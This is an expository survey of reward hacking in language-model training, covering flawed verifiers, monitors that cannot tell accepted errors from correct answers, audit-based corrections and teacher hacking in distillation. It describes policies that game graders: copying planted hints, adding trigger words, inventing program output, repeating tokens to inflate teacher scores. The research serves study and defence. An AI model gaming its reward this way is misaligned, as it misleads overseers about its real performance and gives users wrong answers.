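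Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a contextual bandit, a small problem in which the policy picks one response to each prompt from a fixed list. In their main set-up, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so the hacked share $q$ grows from the outset only if it starts above 0.25. Correctness rose throughout the run when $q$ started at 0.1 and fell throughout when it started at 0.5. When $q$ started at 0.3, correctness rose at first, because the verifier was accepting more responses, and later fell.

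With the hacked share starting at 0.3, changing only the features of the rejected responses moved the initial leakage from +1 to −3, which turned an early fall in correctness into a steady rise. Counting accepted errors is therefore not enough to predict what training will do next. The formula also describes only one moment, since the scores change with the policy, and a trainer can't evaluate it in a real run without knowing which accepted responses are errors.

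### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose a judge accepts both "get your blood pressure checked today" and "take paracetamol and lie down" as answers to the pregnancy question. Both are good advice in world A, but the second is dangerous in world B.

Two training runs, one in each world, start with the same policy, verifier and random seed. The first prompt is the same, so the policy writes the same response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and training makes the same update. Every later step therefore also starts from the same policy in both runs, and the two logs are identical.

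An alarm computed from the log must go off in both worlds or in neither. A monitor's detection rate when there are accepted errors therefore equals its false-alarm rate when there are none. Better logging doesn't help, because the proof holds even when the log includes all of the policy's probabilities and gradients.

Knowing that some accepted responses are errors doesn't help either. In a third world, C, paracetamol is the right advice and the blood pressure check is wrong. Worlds B and C both contain accepted errors and produce the same log. Any verdict on either answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the monitor does no better than chance in at least one of them.

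Moya and colleagues use the term "selective control" for making accepted errors less probable without making correct responses less probable. This doesn't require identifying the errors, but a method that uses only the log still can't achieve it in both world B and world C. The method makes the same update in both, and an update that achieves selective control in B makes correct responses less probable in C.

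This limit also applies to the usual penalty on drift. If the KL divergence from the reference model is $K$, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 0.1 when $K$ is 0.02. But a penalty of strength $\beta$ guarantees only that $K$ stays below $(1-p_0)/\beta$ for a run that starts at the reference model, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. With $p_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 6, which is too large to restrict anything. Even a tight bound limits only the size of the change, not its direction. In the bandit, Moya and colleagues also tried penalising steep reward gradients. Changing the strength of that penalty changed which of two opposite worlds it helped, but no update was selective in both.

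*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an early result on this question. A robot observes a high reward when it stands in the shower, but that reward may be corrupt. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be corrupt. The robot has no way to choose between the two without some assumption about what corruption can look like.

### How much the proof rules out

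The proof is short because the guarantee it rules out is demanding. The monitor would have to work for every assignment of correctness compatible with the verifier, including one where 17 × 24 is not 408. In practice, trainers know more about the task than this guarantee lets the monitor assume. An engineer who reads the log and sees that the judge has been accepting a single colon as an answer will know that something is wrong, but that knowledge comes from the engineer, not from the rewards. Moya and colleagues accept that monitors can succeed on particular tasks, but their result means that any such success depends on an assumption about the task.

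They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Without this assumption, the growth formula still describes the accepted responses, but total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, because the policy may stop producing correct answers that the verifier rejects. The limits on detection still hold, because wrongful rejections only add compatible worlds.

The third assumption is that the verifier and the set of prompts stay fixed. If trainers add tests halfway through a run, $p$ and $q$ can jump without any change in the policy, and the growth formula doesn't cover such jumps. Tests based on new knowledge of the task also add the kind of information that the proof excludes.

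### What counts as outside information

Detection therefore needs information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier. The most direct source is an audit, which gives the true label of a response. If 10% of accepted responses are errors, a random sample of 30 accepted responses has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. A doctor could read 30 answers in an afternoon, so the limit on detection is easy to overcome wherever someone can supply reliable labels.

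A teacher or a second judge would take fewer resources, but it is less clear that either would help separate worlds B and C. The teacher's probabilities come from its weights, which are the same in both worlds, so adding them to the log doesn't separate the two unless we also assume something about the teacher, for instance that it usually gives correct responses a higher probability than accepted errors. Under that assumption, if the teacher gives the blood pressure check the higher probability, world C becomes unlikely.

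How reasonable this assumption is depends on where the teacher's knowledge came from. A teacher trained on a judge's verdicts is unlikely to expose that judge's mistakes. A self-teacher that reads only the verifier's feedback is slightly more useful because it may have some medical knowledge from its original training, but the policy has that knowledge too. A self-teacher with a physician's rubric in its prompt has new information, as does a judge with a reference answer. Even with that information, a teacher or judge can expose only the verifier's errors that it doesn't share.

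### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also change the course of training. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the reward. The simplest method, raw audit correction, adds a push against accepted errors and moves the policy along

$$g_R - \lambda\,\nabla p_H$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Since $g_R = \nabla p_G + \nabla p_H$, setting $\lambda$ to 1 and auditing every accepted response amounts to training on the true labels. A stronger push can do damage, because correct responses and accepted errors often have a lot in common, and an update against the errors can make both less probable.

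Projected audit correction removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate:

$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{g_R\, g_R^{\top}}{\|g_R\|^2}$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $P_\perp$ removes the component along $g_R$. The probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct response plus that of an accepted error, so a correction that leaves acceptance unchanged must add as much probability to correct responses as it removes from accepted errors.

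Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common whenever

$$\lambda\,\|P_\perp \nabla p_H\|^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g_R$$

which means that the correction outweighs the push towards errors from the reward. They also bound the hacked share over time:

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \big(q(0) - q_\infty\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

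$D$ is an upper limit on how fast the reward alone would raise $z$, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. Over time the bound approaches $q_\infty$, which is 0.05 if $D$ is 0.4 and $\lambda\kappa$ is 2.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce. The bound also requires $\|P_\perp \nabla p_H\|^2/p$ to stay above $\kappa q$. This condition becomes harder to meet as the correction succeeds, because $\nabla p_H$ equals $p_H \bar s_H$, which tends to shrink as errors become rare, so the bound is more useful for reducing a large hacked share than for eliminating a small one.

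Trainers don't always need to audit every accepted response. If they audit a random quarter and count each error they find four times, the estimate of $\nabla p_H$ is right on average, although the estimate from a single batch can point in the wrong direction.

In a bandit with a neural network as the policy, projected correction made errors rarer and correct responses more common. Raw correction at first made both rarer. Moya and colleagues then tried both methods on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one wrong digit before it, so copying the hint always produced an accepted error. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied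 hints and answers that the verifier rejects. Each run then used 320 responses. The results on test prompts were as follows:

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
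| Raw correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With GRPO alone, the reward looked excellent while correct answers almost disappeared. Both corrections reversed this, and with projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 labels per run on average. Projection sped up learning, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% for raw correction under full auditing, but it had no advantage by the end, so the labels seem to matter much more than the projection.

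This test was easy because the researchers had taught the model the main error in advance and the labels were exact. A policy that exploits a medical judge might find many different errors, some too rare for 72 audits to catch.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Audits also let trainers estimate how often a verifier is wrong. These error rates are most informative when the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts) and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct responses that it rejects). A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

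$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, correct responses get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7 and the learning signal is 70% as strong as with an exact verifier. GRPO rescales the signal again when it divides by the standard deviation.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rate or Fate?* that the policy learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They tested this by randomly flipping unit test results while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

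| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The standard deviation of the rewards helps to explain this. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J$ divided by this standard deviation. At the start of training, this difference is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives.

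Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and their theory leaves out the KL penalty at that point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a fixed penalty, random errors make the final policy strictly worse. The difference may be tiny if the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is small. For a prompt that the reference model answers correctly half the time, with the error rates 0.2 and 0.1, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 85% when $\beta$ is 1, compared with nearly 100% for an exact verifier. When $\beta$ is 0.1, both figures are practically 100%.

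El Mansouri and colleagues also use estimated error rates to correct the updates, which improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 points. But estimating the rates requires labelled data, so this method needs outside information too.

Systematic errors are worse because they depend on some feature of the response that a policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with an exact verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

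With "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly went on reasoning correctly. It then received the full reward whether or not its answer was right, so the reward no longer trained it to answer correctly. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the word would receive from an exact verifier. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau.

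The formula for random errors can't explain the collapse. This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ never fell below zero, and the formula predicts drift at worst.

Error rates measured before training can also mislead. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and its false-negative rate started close to 1. This only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and another got past the language detector by repeating English words.

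Occasional use of an exact verifier helped, as audits do. With one at every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything, so almost all further learning came from the steps that used the exact verifier.

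## What does it mean when a teacher and a verifier disagree?

A trainer can use a teacher to check a verifier's scores. If a policy learns to exploit one of these graders, its scores from that grader should rise without a matching rise from the other, and the two should start to rank responses differently. However, teachers and verifiers also disagree for reasons unrelated to hacking.

### The four cases

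Suppose for the moment that each grader simply approves or disapproves of a response. When both approve, the response is probably good, and when both disapprove, it is probably bad, unless the graders share a mistake. When only one approves, there are several possible explanations:

| Who approves | Possible explanation | Example for the pregnancy question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | The policy has exploited the teacher | A long, repetitive answer in which every word is easy to predict |
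| Only the teacher | The teacher has made an ordinary mistake | "Take paracetamol and lie down", a common reply to a headache |
| Only the teacher | The verifier is too strict | "Get your blood pressure measured this afternoon", when the judge looks for the word "today" |
| Only the verifier | The policy has exploited the verifier | Forty warning signs, some of them invented |
| Only the verifier | The response is valid but unfamiliar to the teacher | Correct advice in the clipped style of a midwife's notes |

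The two verdicts alone don't reveal which explanation is right.

Mixed cases occur even in mathematics, where a program checks the answer. Cui and colleagues read some of the responses behind their results. On two problems from the 2026 AIME, the checker had accepted none of the original student's 1,024 responses, although some contained valid solutions. In three other cases, it had accepted a distilled student's answer that rested on an invalid derivation. A teacher that disagreed with the checker in any of these cases would have been right.

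Both kinds of disagreement cause problems in ordinary distillation. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* that the student unlearns a correct solution if the teacher assigns it a low probability. If the teacher assigns a high probability to a wrong solution, distillation does little to move the student away from it.

Sometimes a teacher and a verifier disagree even though neither has made a mistake. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, observe that a teacher may prefer a step that the student can't follow up. Suppose a student chooses equally often between a simple method, which it completes correctly 60% of the time, and an elegant one, which it completes correctly 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 40%, but this falls to 28% if it copies a teacher that picks the elegant method 80% of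 the time.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the student's probabilities at one step move towards the teacher's, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(A(h,a),\,Q(h,a)\big)$$

where $A(h,a)$ is the distillation advantage of token $a$ and $Q(h,a)$ is the student's chance of success if it continues alone after that token. If the covariance is negative, a small step towards the teacher lowers the expected reward.

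### Putting a number on disagreement

A teacher supplies probabilities, not approval, so any measure of disagreement has to turn those probabilities into a verdict on the whole response. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) does this for its training method, Group-Calibrated On-Policy Distillation (GC-OPD). The teacher's score for response $i$ is the average of its token advantages:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} A_{i,t}$$

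where $T_i$ is the number of tokens and $A_{i,t}$ is the teacher's log-probability for token $t$ minus the student's. Averaging keeps the score from growing with the length of the response. GC-OPD then normalises both the scores and the verifier's rewards within each rollout group, as GRPO does. Writing $\tilde s_i$ and $\tilde R_i$ for the results, and $P$ for all pairs in which the verifier gives $i$ a higher reward than $j$, the three measures are

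$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\mathbf{1}[\tilde s_i < \tilde s_j], \qquad g = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(\tilde s_i - \tilde s_j), \qquad \rho_i = \tilde R_i - \tilde s_i$$

The pairwise disagreement rate $d$ is the share of these pairs that the teacher ranks in the opposite order. The preference gap $g$ also accounts for how strongly the teacher prefers one response, and is negative if the teacher on balance favours the responses with lower rewards. The signed residual $\rho_i$ is defined for a single response, and is positive if the verifier rates that response higher, relative to the group, than the teacher does.

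Take four responses, two of which the verifier accepts:

| Response | Reward | Teacher's score | Normalised reward | Normalised score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | −0.2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| X | 1 | −0.6 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 1.37 |
| Y | 0 | −0.3 | −1.00 | 0.73 | −1.73 |
| Z | 0 | −0.9 | −1.00 | −1.46 | 0.46 |

The verifier prefers W and X to Y and Z, which gives four pairs. The teacher agrees on three of them but prefers Y to X, so the disagreement rate is 25%. The differences in the teacher's normalised scores are 0.37, 2.56, −1.10 and 1.10. Their average, the preference gap, is about 0.73. X and Y, the pair the teacher and verifier rank differently, have the largest residuals. Z also has a residual of 0.46, although both graders put it at the bottom, because the teacher's score for it is further below average than its reward.

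*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation between rewards and teacher scores within a group. Its score is a sum over tokens instead of an average, and compares the teacher with the student's starting point instead of the current student. The correlation in the example is 0.37. With pass-or-fail rewards, the correlation equals the preference gap times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that pass, so the two measures give much the same information.

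A correlation computed from a few responses is very noisy. If a teacher's scores were unrelated to the rewards, the correlation in groups of four would still have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. Shi and colleagues train with groups of four, and found that the correlation was positive on average throughout training but varied widely between groups. Much of that variation could be chance, so an alarm based on this correlation would have to average over many prompts.

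A more serious limitation is that all these measures work only when the verifier gives different rewards within a group. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, about 65% of groups had identical rewards, and the share rose during training as more groups became entirely correct. A hacked verifier also produces groups with identical rewards. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses by the end of GRPO training, and nearly all of them were wrong. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight would contain no rejected response, leaving no pair on which a teacher could disagree with the verifier. The disagreement rate is therefore most useful while a policy is still learning to exploit the verifier.

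Akhondzadeh and colleagues judge each response separately instead of comparing it with its group. The teacher approves of a response if it gives the response a higher probability than the student does. By this standard, the teacher disapproves of all four responses in the example, including W, which it ranks first. This is typical, because the average score of a student's own responses is minus the student's KL divergence from the teacher, which can't be positive. Disagreement rates under these two definitions of approval therefore can't be compared.

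### Disagreement without hacking

*Beyond Teacher Likelihood* measured how disagreement changes with input length. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight responses to each of 3,659 prompts. Each prompt asked the model either to extract data from several tables or to find every relevant item in a long text. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model, and the verifier gave partial credit for incomplete answers.

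| Task | Disagreement, inputs under 8K tokens | Disagreement, 32K to 64K tokens | Preference gap, under 8K | Preference gap, 32K to 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting tables | 40.6% | 64.0% | +0.35 | −0.37 |
| Finding every item | 35.2% | 60.2% | +0.65 | −0.35 |

Random scores would disagree with the verifier about half the time, so on the longest inputs the teacher did worse than chance. Reward hacking can't explain the increase in disagreement, because the responses were fixed and nobody had trained the student against either grader.

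This is probably because the teacher scores one token at a time. Every row in an incomplete table can look plausible, and the teacher's score doesn't drop where a row is missing. Similarly, an answer to the pregnancy question that omits the blood pressure check may contain no improbable word. But the comparison is between different prompts, so the longer ones may also have been harder in other ways.

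Long responses cause a similar problem. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher complete the beginnings of a 1.5-billion-parameter student's solutions to AIME problems. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. It stayed more confident when continuing its own text. The decline was steepest at about 7,400 tokens before distillation and 7,000 afterwards. Reasoning models often write longer responses as training goes on, so a teacher's scores can become less reliable over a run even if the policy isn't exploiting anything.

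Disagreement is also common at the level of single tokens. *SG-OPD* (2026) describes sign-gated on-policy distillation, which compares the verifier's advantage for the whole response with the teacher's advantage for each token. The two conflict if, for instance, the response is correct but contains an unnecessary "Check:" to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. In a successful run on mathematics, the two advantages had the same sign on 30% of tokens and opposite signs on 34%, while at least one was close to zero on the remaining 36%. The share with opposite signs never fell below 31%.

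Disagreement can grow while a student improves. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the share of tokens in responses on which the teacher and verifier agreed fell from about 90% to 70% during training. They attribute this to the shrinking gap between teacher and student. Part of the drop may come from correct responses becoming more common, since by their measure the teacher rates most of the student's responses unfavorably, right or wrong.

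A rise in disagreement from 40% to 64% could just mean that the prompts got longer, so a trainer needs to know how much disagreement a healthy run produces on the same kinds of prompts, with inputs and responses of similar length.

### When the teacher is the grader being hacked

Cui and colleagues found a case where disagreement did point to hacking. They compared a successful distillation run with one that collapsed. In the collapsed run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems. The base model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

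Before training, the researchers ranked the student's responses by the teacher's average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. In the successful run, responses with a higher average advantage were more often correct and closer to the teacher's usual length. In the other run, the top tenth had almost no correct responses and many very long, repetitive ones. One of these, to a problem about walking speed, began with a few stray characters and then repeated "T 10" 2,043 times until it reached the length limit.

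Training then made such responses common:

| Model in the collapsed run | Accuracy | Responses at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose a little, so this counts as reward hacking only if the answers were also meant to be readable and to end, which any user would expect.

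The teacher probably gives high scores to text it never writes because the score is an average over tokens, though Cui and colleagues did not test this. Once a phrase has repeated a few dozen times, teacher and student both predict the next repetition with near certainty, so the advantage of each repeated token is close to zero. Zero is a good score because most responses have negative averages. A response with 100 bad tokens at −2 each and 7,900 repeated tokens at zero averages −0.025, far above the −0.2 of the best response in the earlier example.

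The loss and average advantage settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one, because the student was learning the teacher's preferences very well. Cui and colleagues measured this by comparing the responses that the teacher had most and least preferred before training. In the successful run, the student came to favour the most preferred responses over the least preferred by only 0.07 in average log-probability per token, compared with about 26 in the collapsed run.

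A verifier that only checked answers would have been of limited use. At 0.2% accuracy, a group of eight responses has less than a 2% chance of including a correct one, so there are almost no pairs of correct and incorrect responses from which to compute a disagreement rate. The clearest warning sign was that the responses the teacher scored highest were long and repetitive, which a short program can detect without an answer key.

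Filtering responses by length alone also reduced the damage. When Cui and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit from the training loss, the student recovered, and its average accuracy across four competitions rose from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed. Starting with a student already trained on worked solutions prevented the collapse and gave 16.38%. That student was better to begin with, but it also produced few of the responses that the teacher wrongly preferred.

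Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, had already defined this kind of failure as teacher hacking, in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the distribution of good responses that the teacher only approximates. To measure both distances, they used a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, in place of that distribution. They trained a smaller teacher and student on some of the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into the student.

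Training for 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher-written responses produced teacher hacking. The student kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Teacher hacking did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every batch, or when training stopped after one to three passes.

Their method for detecting teacher hacking doesn't need a verifier. In runs without teacher hacking, the distance to the teacher followed a power law, so each doubling of training time reduced it by the same proportion. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and teacher hacking coincided with a bend in that line. They used an oracle to establish that hacking had occurred, but a trainer without one could still watch for the bend.

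The bend in the curve of the student's distance to the teacher is a poor guide to how bad the hacking is. When Tiapkin and colleagues used fewer prompts with more responses to each, the student ended up further from the oracle, but the curve hardly changed. An alarm based on the bend might have missed Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, because its training curves settled smoothly.

That run also shows that fresh responses from the student don't always prevent the problem. The results may differ because Tiapkin and colleagues' students had already learned from the oracle's responses, while the student that collapsed was a base model that answered almost nothing correctly. Cui and colleagues' success with a better-prepared student supports this explanation.

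### What training methods do about it

Several methods use the verifier to adjust a teacher's influence where the two disagree. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in per cent. The rows come from different models and tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Treatment of disagreement | Ordinary distillation | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC-OPD, from *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* | Adds a correction towards the verifier's ranking | 43.56 | 44.65 |
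| Verifiable On-Policy Distillation, from Shi and colleagues | Weakens the teacher's pull on the whole group | 64.71 | 66.38 |
| Sign gating, from *SG-OPD* | Doesn't amplify the teacher's signal on that token | 27.55 | 29.53 |
| Reward gating, from Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Drops the response | 44.02 | 46.94 |

GC-OPD adds part of the residual to each token's advantage:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\, c_{i,t}\,\rho_i$$

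Here $\beta$ is 0.1, and $c_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 2, with higher values for tokens that the teacher scores higher than the rest of the response. If $c_{i,t}$ were always 1, the average scores in the earlier example would change from −0.2, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.9 to about −0.21, −0.46, −0.47 and −0.85. This would put X just ahead of Y, matching the verifier's order.

In a real example, a 17,265-token prompt asked which of four matrices gained most from a memory optimisation. Two of the student's eight responses gave the reference answer, B, and six gave D. The teacher scored D higher on average (−1.28, against −1.52 for B), and the correction reversed the order (−1.40 for D and −1.17 for B). *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* notes that the text supports B but contains no direct measurement of the speed-up. Even here, then, siding with the verifier depends on trusting the reference answer.

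The ablations suggest that the verifier's information helps, but they leave the value of the residual uncertain. Strengthening the teacher's own signal instead gave 43.60%, almost no gain. Adding the normalised reward directly gave 44.19%, and using the residual gave 44.65%. The residual's advantage over the direct reward comes from one of the five benchmarks, CorpusQA. Without that benchmark, the direct reward would have done slightly better. Spreading the residual evenly over the tokens gave 44.28%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of half a point mean little.

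Shi and colleagues change the teacher's target probabilities for a whole group according to the correlation $c$:

$$q(a \mid h) \propto \pi_T(a \mid h)^{1+\lambda c}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)^{-\lambda c}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student before training and $\lambda$ is 0.25. When the graders agree, the target moves beyond the teacher, further from where the student started. When they disagree, it moves back towards the student. In the earlier example of a student about to name a headache drug, "ibuprofen" had a probability of 50% under the student and 5% under the teacher. If that student had not yet been trained, the target for "ibuprofen" would be 2.4% with a correlation of 1, and 10% with a correlation of −1. Even total disagreement leaves the student moving mostly towards the teacher.

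Groups with identical rewards have no correlation, so for them the method moves beyond the teacher by a fixed amount. Doing this in every group gave 65.25%, so adapting to disagreement accounts for about 1.1 points of the gain. Adding a GRPO loss to ordinary distillation gave 64.75%.

Sign gating also moves beyond the teacher, but only on tokens where the teacher's preference agrees with the verifier's verdict. Moving beyond the teacher equally on all tokens reduced accuracy to 24.71%, while the gate alone raised it to 28.78%. (The remaining gain in the table comes from training on some of the teacher's own correct solutions early in the run.) In the best run, tokens in conflict still got the ordinary distillation update. Replacing that update with the verifier's advantage gave an accuracy of 27.06%, lower than with ordinary distillation. So following the teacher on disputed tokens worked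 better than following the verifier, even though the verifier was reliable.

Reward gating trains only on responses where the teacher and verifier agree. It keeps a response with a positive GRPO advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a response with a zero or negative advantage if the teacher assigns it a lower one. Oddly, if every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the formula keeps only the responses to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does.

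Xu and colleagues object to discarding disputed feedback, because disagreement with the outcome doesn't prove that a teacher's correction is harmful. A response can fail because of one bad step while the teacher is right about all the others. Their method gives disputed tokens less weight and keeps the total weight of the response the same. The adjustment is very small, since a token's advantage has to be about 1,000 times the median size in its response before the weighting factor moves from its neutral value of 0.5 to 0.73 or 0.27. Even so, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was higher than with ordinary distillation, by 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

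A verifier can also help decide when to consult the teacher. *DiffGate* (2026) uses it to choose which failed responses get extra guidance. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) uses the verifier to grade the teacher's own answers to a prompt before the student learns from that teacher. This check should catch a teacher that can't solve the problem, but it could miss a failure like the one Cui and colleagues found, where the teacher was far better at answering than at grading.

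All these methods evaluate the teacher against the verifier's verdict. This is reasonable in mathematics, where the verifier is usually right. It is more doubtful for some of the tasks used to train GC-OPD, which include 45 summaries that a program scores by word overlap with a reference. It could be harmful if the verifier is a judge grading medical advice.

Suppose that X in the earlier example is the answer with forty warning signs, some of them invented, and that Y is good advice that the judge rejected because of its wording. GC-OPD would give X the largest upward correction and Y the largest downward one, which would help the policy exploit the judge. Methods that only regulate the teacher's influence are safer because they never use the judge's score itself as a reward. Reward gating would drop X if the teacher assigned it a lower probability than the student did, but this would also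 remove the teacher's signal against the invented warning signs. For such tasks, the residuals seem more useful for choosing which responses a doctor should read, starting with X and Y.

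## Does disagreement with stronger judges expose hacking in open-ended training?

In mathematics, a trainer can check a teacher's scores against a program that is usually right. No such program exists for medical advice, so the obvious alternative is to check the judge used in training against a stronger one. The stronger judge is too expensive to grade every training response, but it can grade a few hundred at intervals. If the policy is learning to exploit the training judge, the two judges' scores should increasingly diverge.

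Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this idea in May 2026. They also compared the policy with and without the rubric in its prompt, and compared judges that could see the rubric with judges that couldn't.

### Two training judges and a panel

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Each subject had two runs, which differed only in the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge disagreed with the majority of three stronger models on about 8% of marks in each subject, less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini.

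Those three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were the reference panel. The panel marked the same responses against the same rubrics, and the same formula turned its marks into a reward, so any gap between the training reward and the panel reward comes from how the judges mark criteria. A criterion counts as met in the panel reward only if all three models mark it as met. This rule lowers the panel reward from the start, which is one reason not to read much into the size of the gap at any one moment.

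### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward usually mixes real improvement with exploited mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but didn't mark as met at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that every panel member rejects:

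$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in X_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of new credits at checkpoint $t$ across all test prompts, $X_t$ is the subset that all three panel members reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for the pregnancy question: the response urges a blood pressure check today (weight 5), lists further warning signs (weight 3) and says who to call (weight 2). The panel agrees with the judge on the last two. But all three members reject the first because the response only says that blood pressure matters in pregnancy, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%. If even one member had accepted that as enough, the rate would have been zero, so the measure leans towards missing errors.

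On 300 test prompts per subject, the rates were as follows:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of what the judge scored as new progress was not scored as progress by any panel member. The same problem occurred with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

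The rise is more informative than the level. A judge that makes mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy isn't exploiting anything, which could account for much of the flat 15% to 28% under the strong judge. A rising rate is harder to explain that way, but it can occur even when wrong credits aren't becoming more frequent. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, it earns fewer genuine new credits, so a constant number of wrong ones makes up a larger share.

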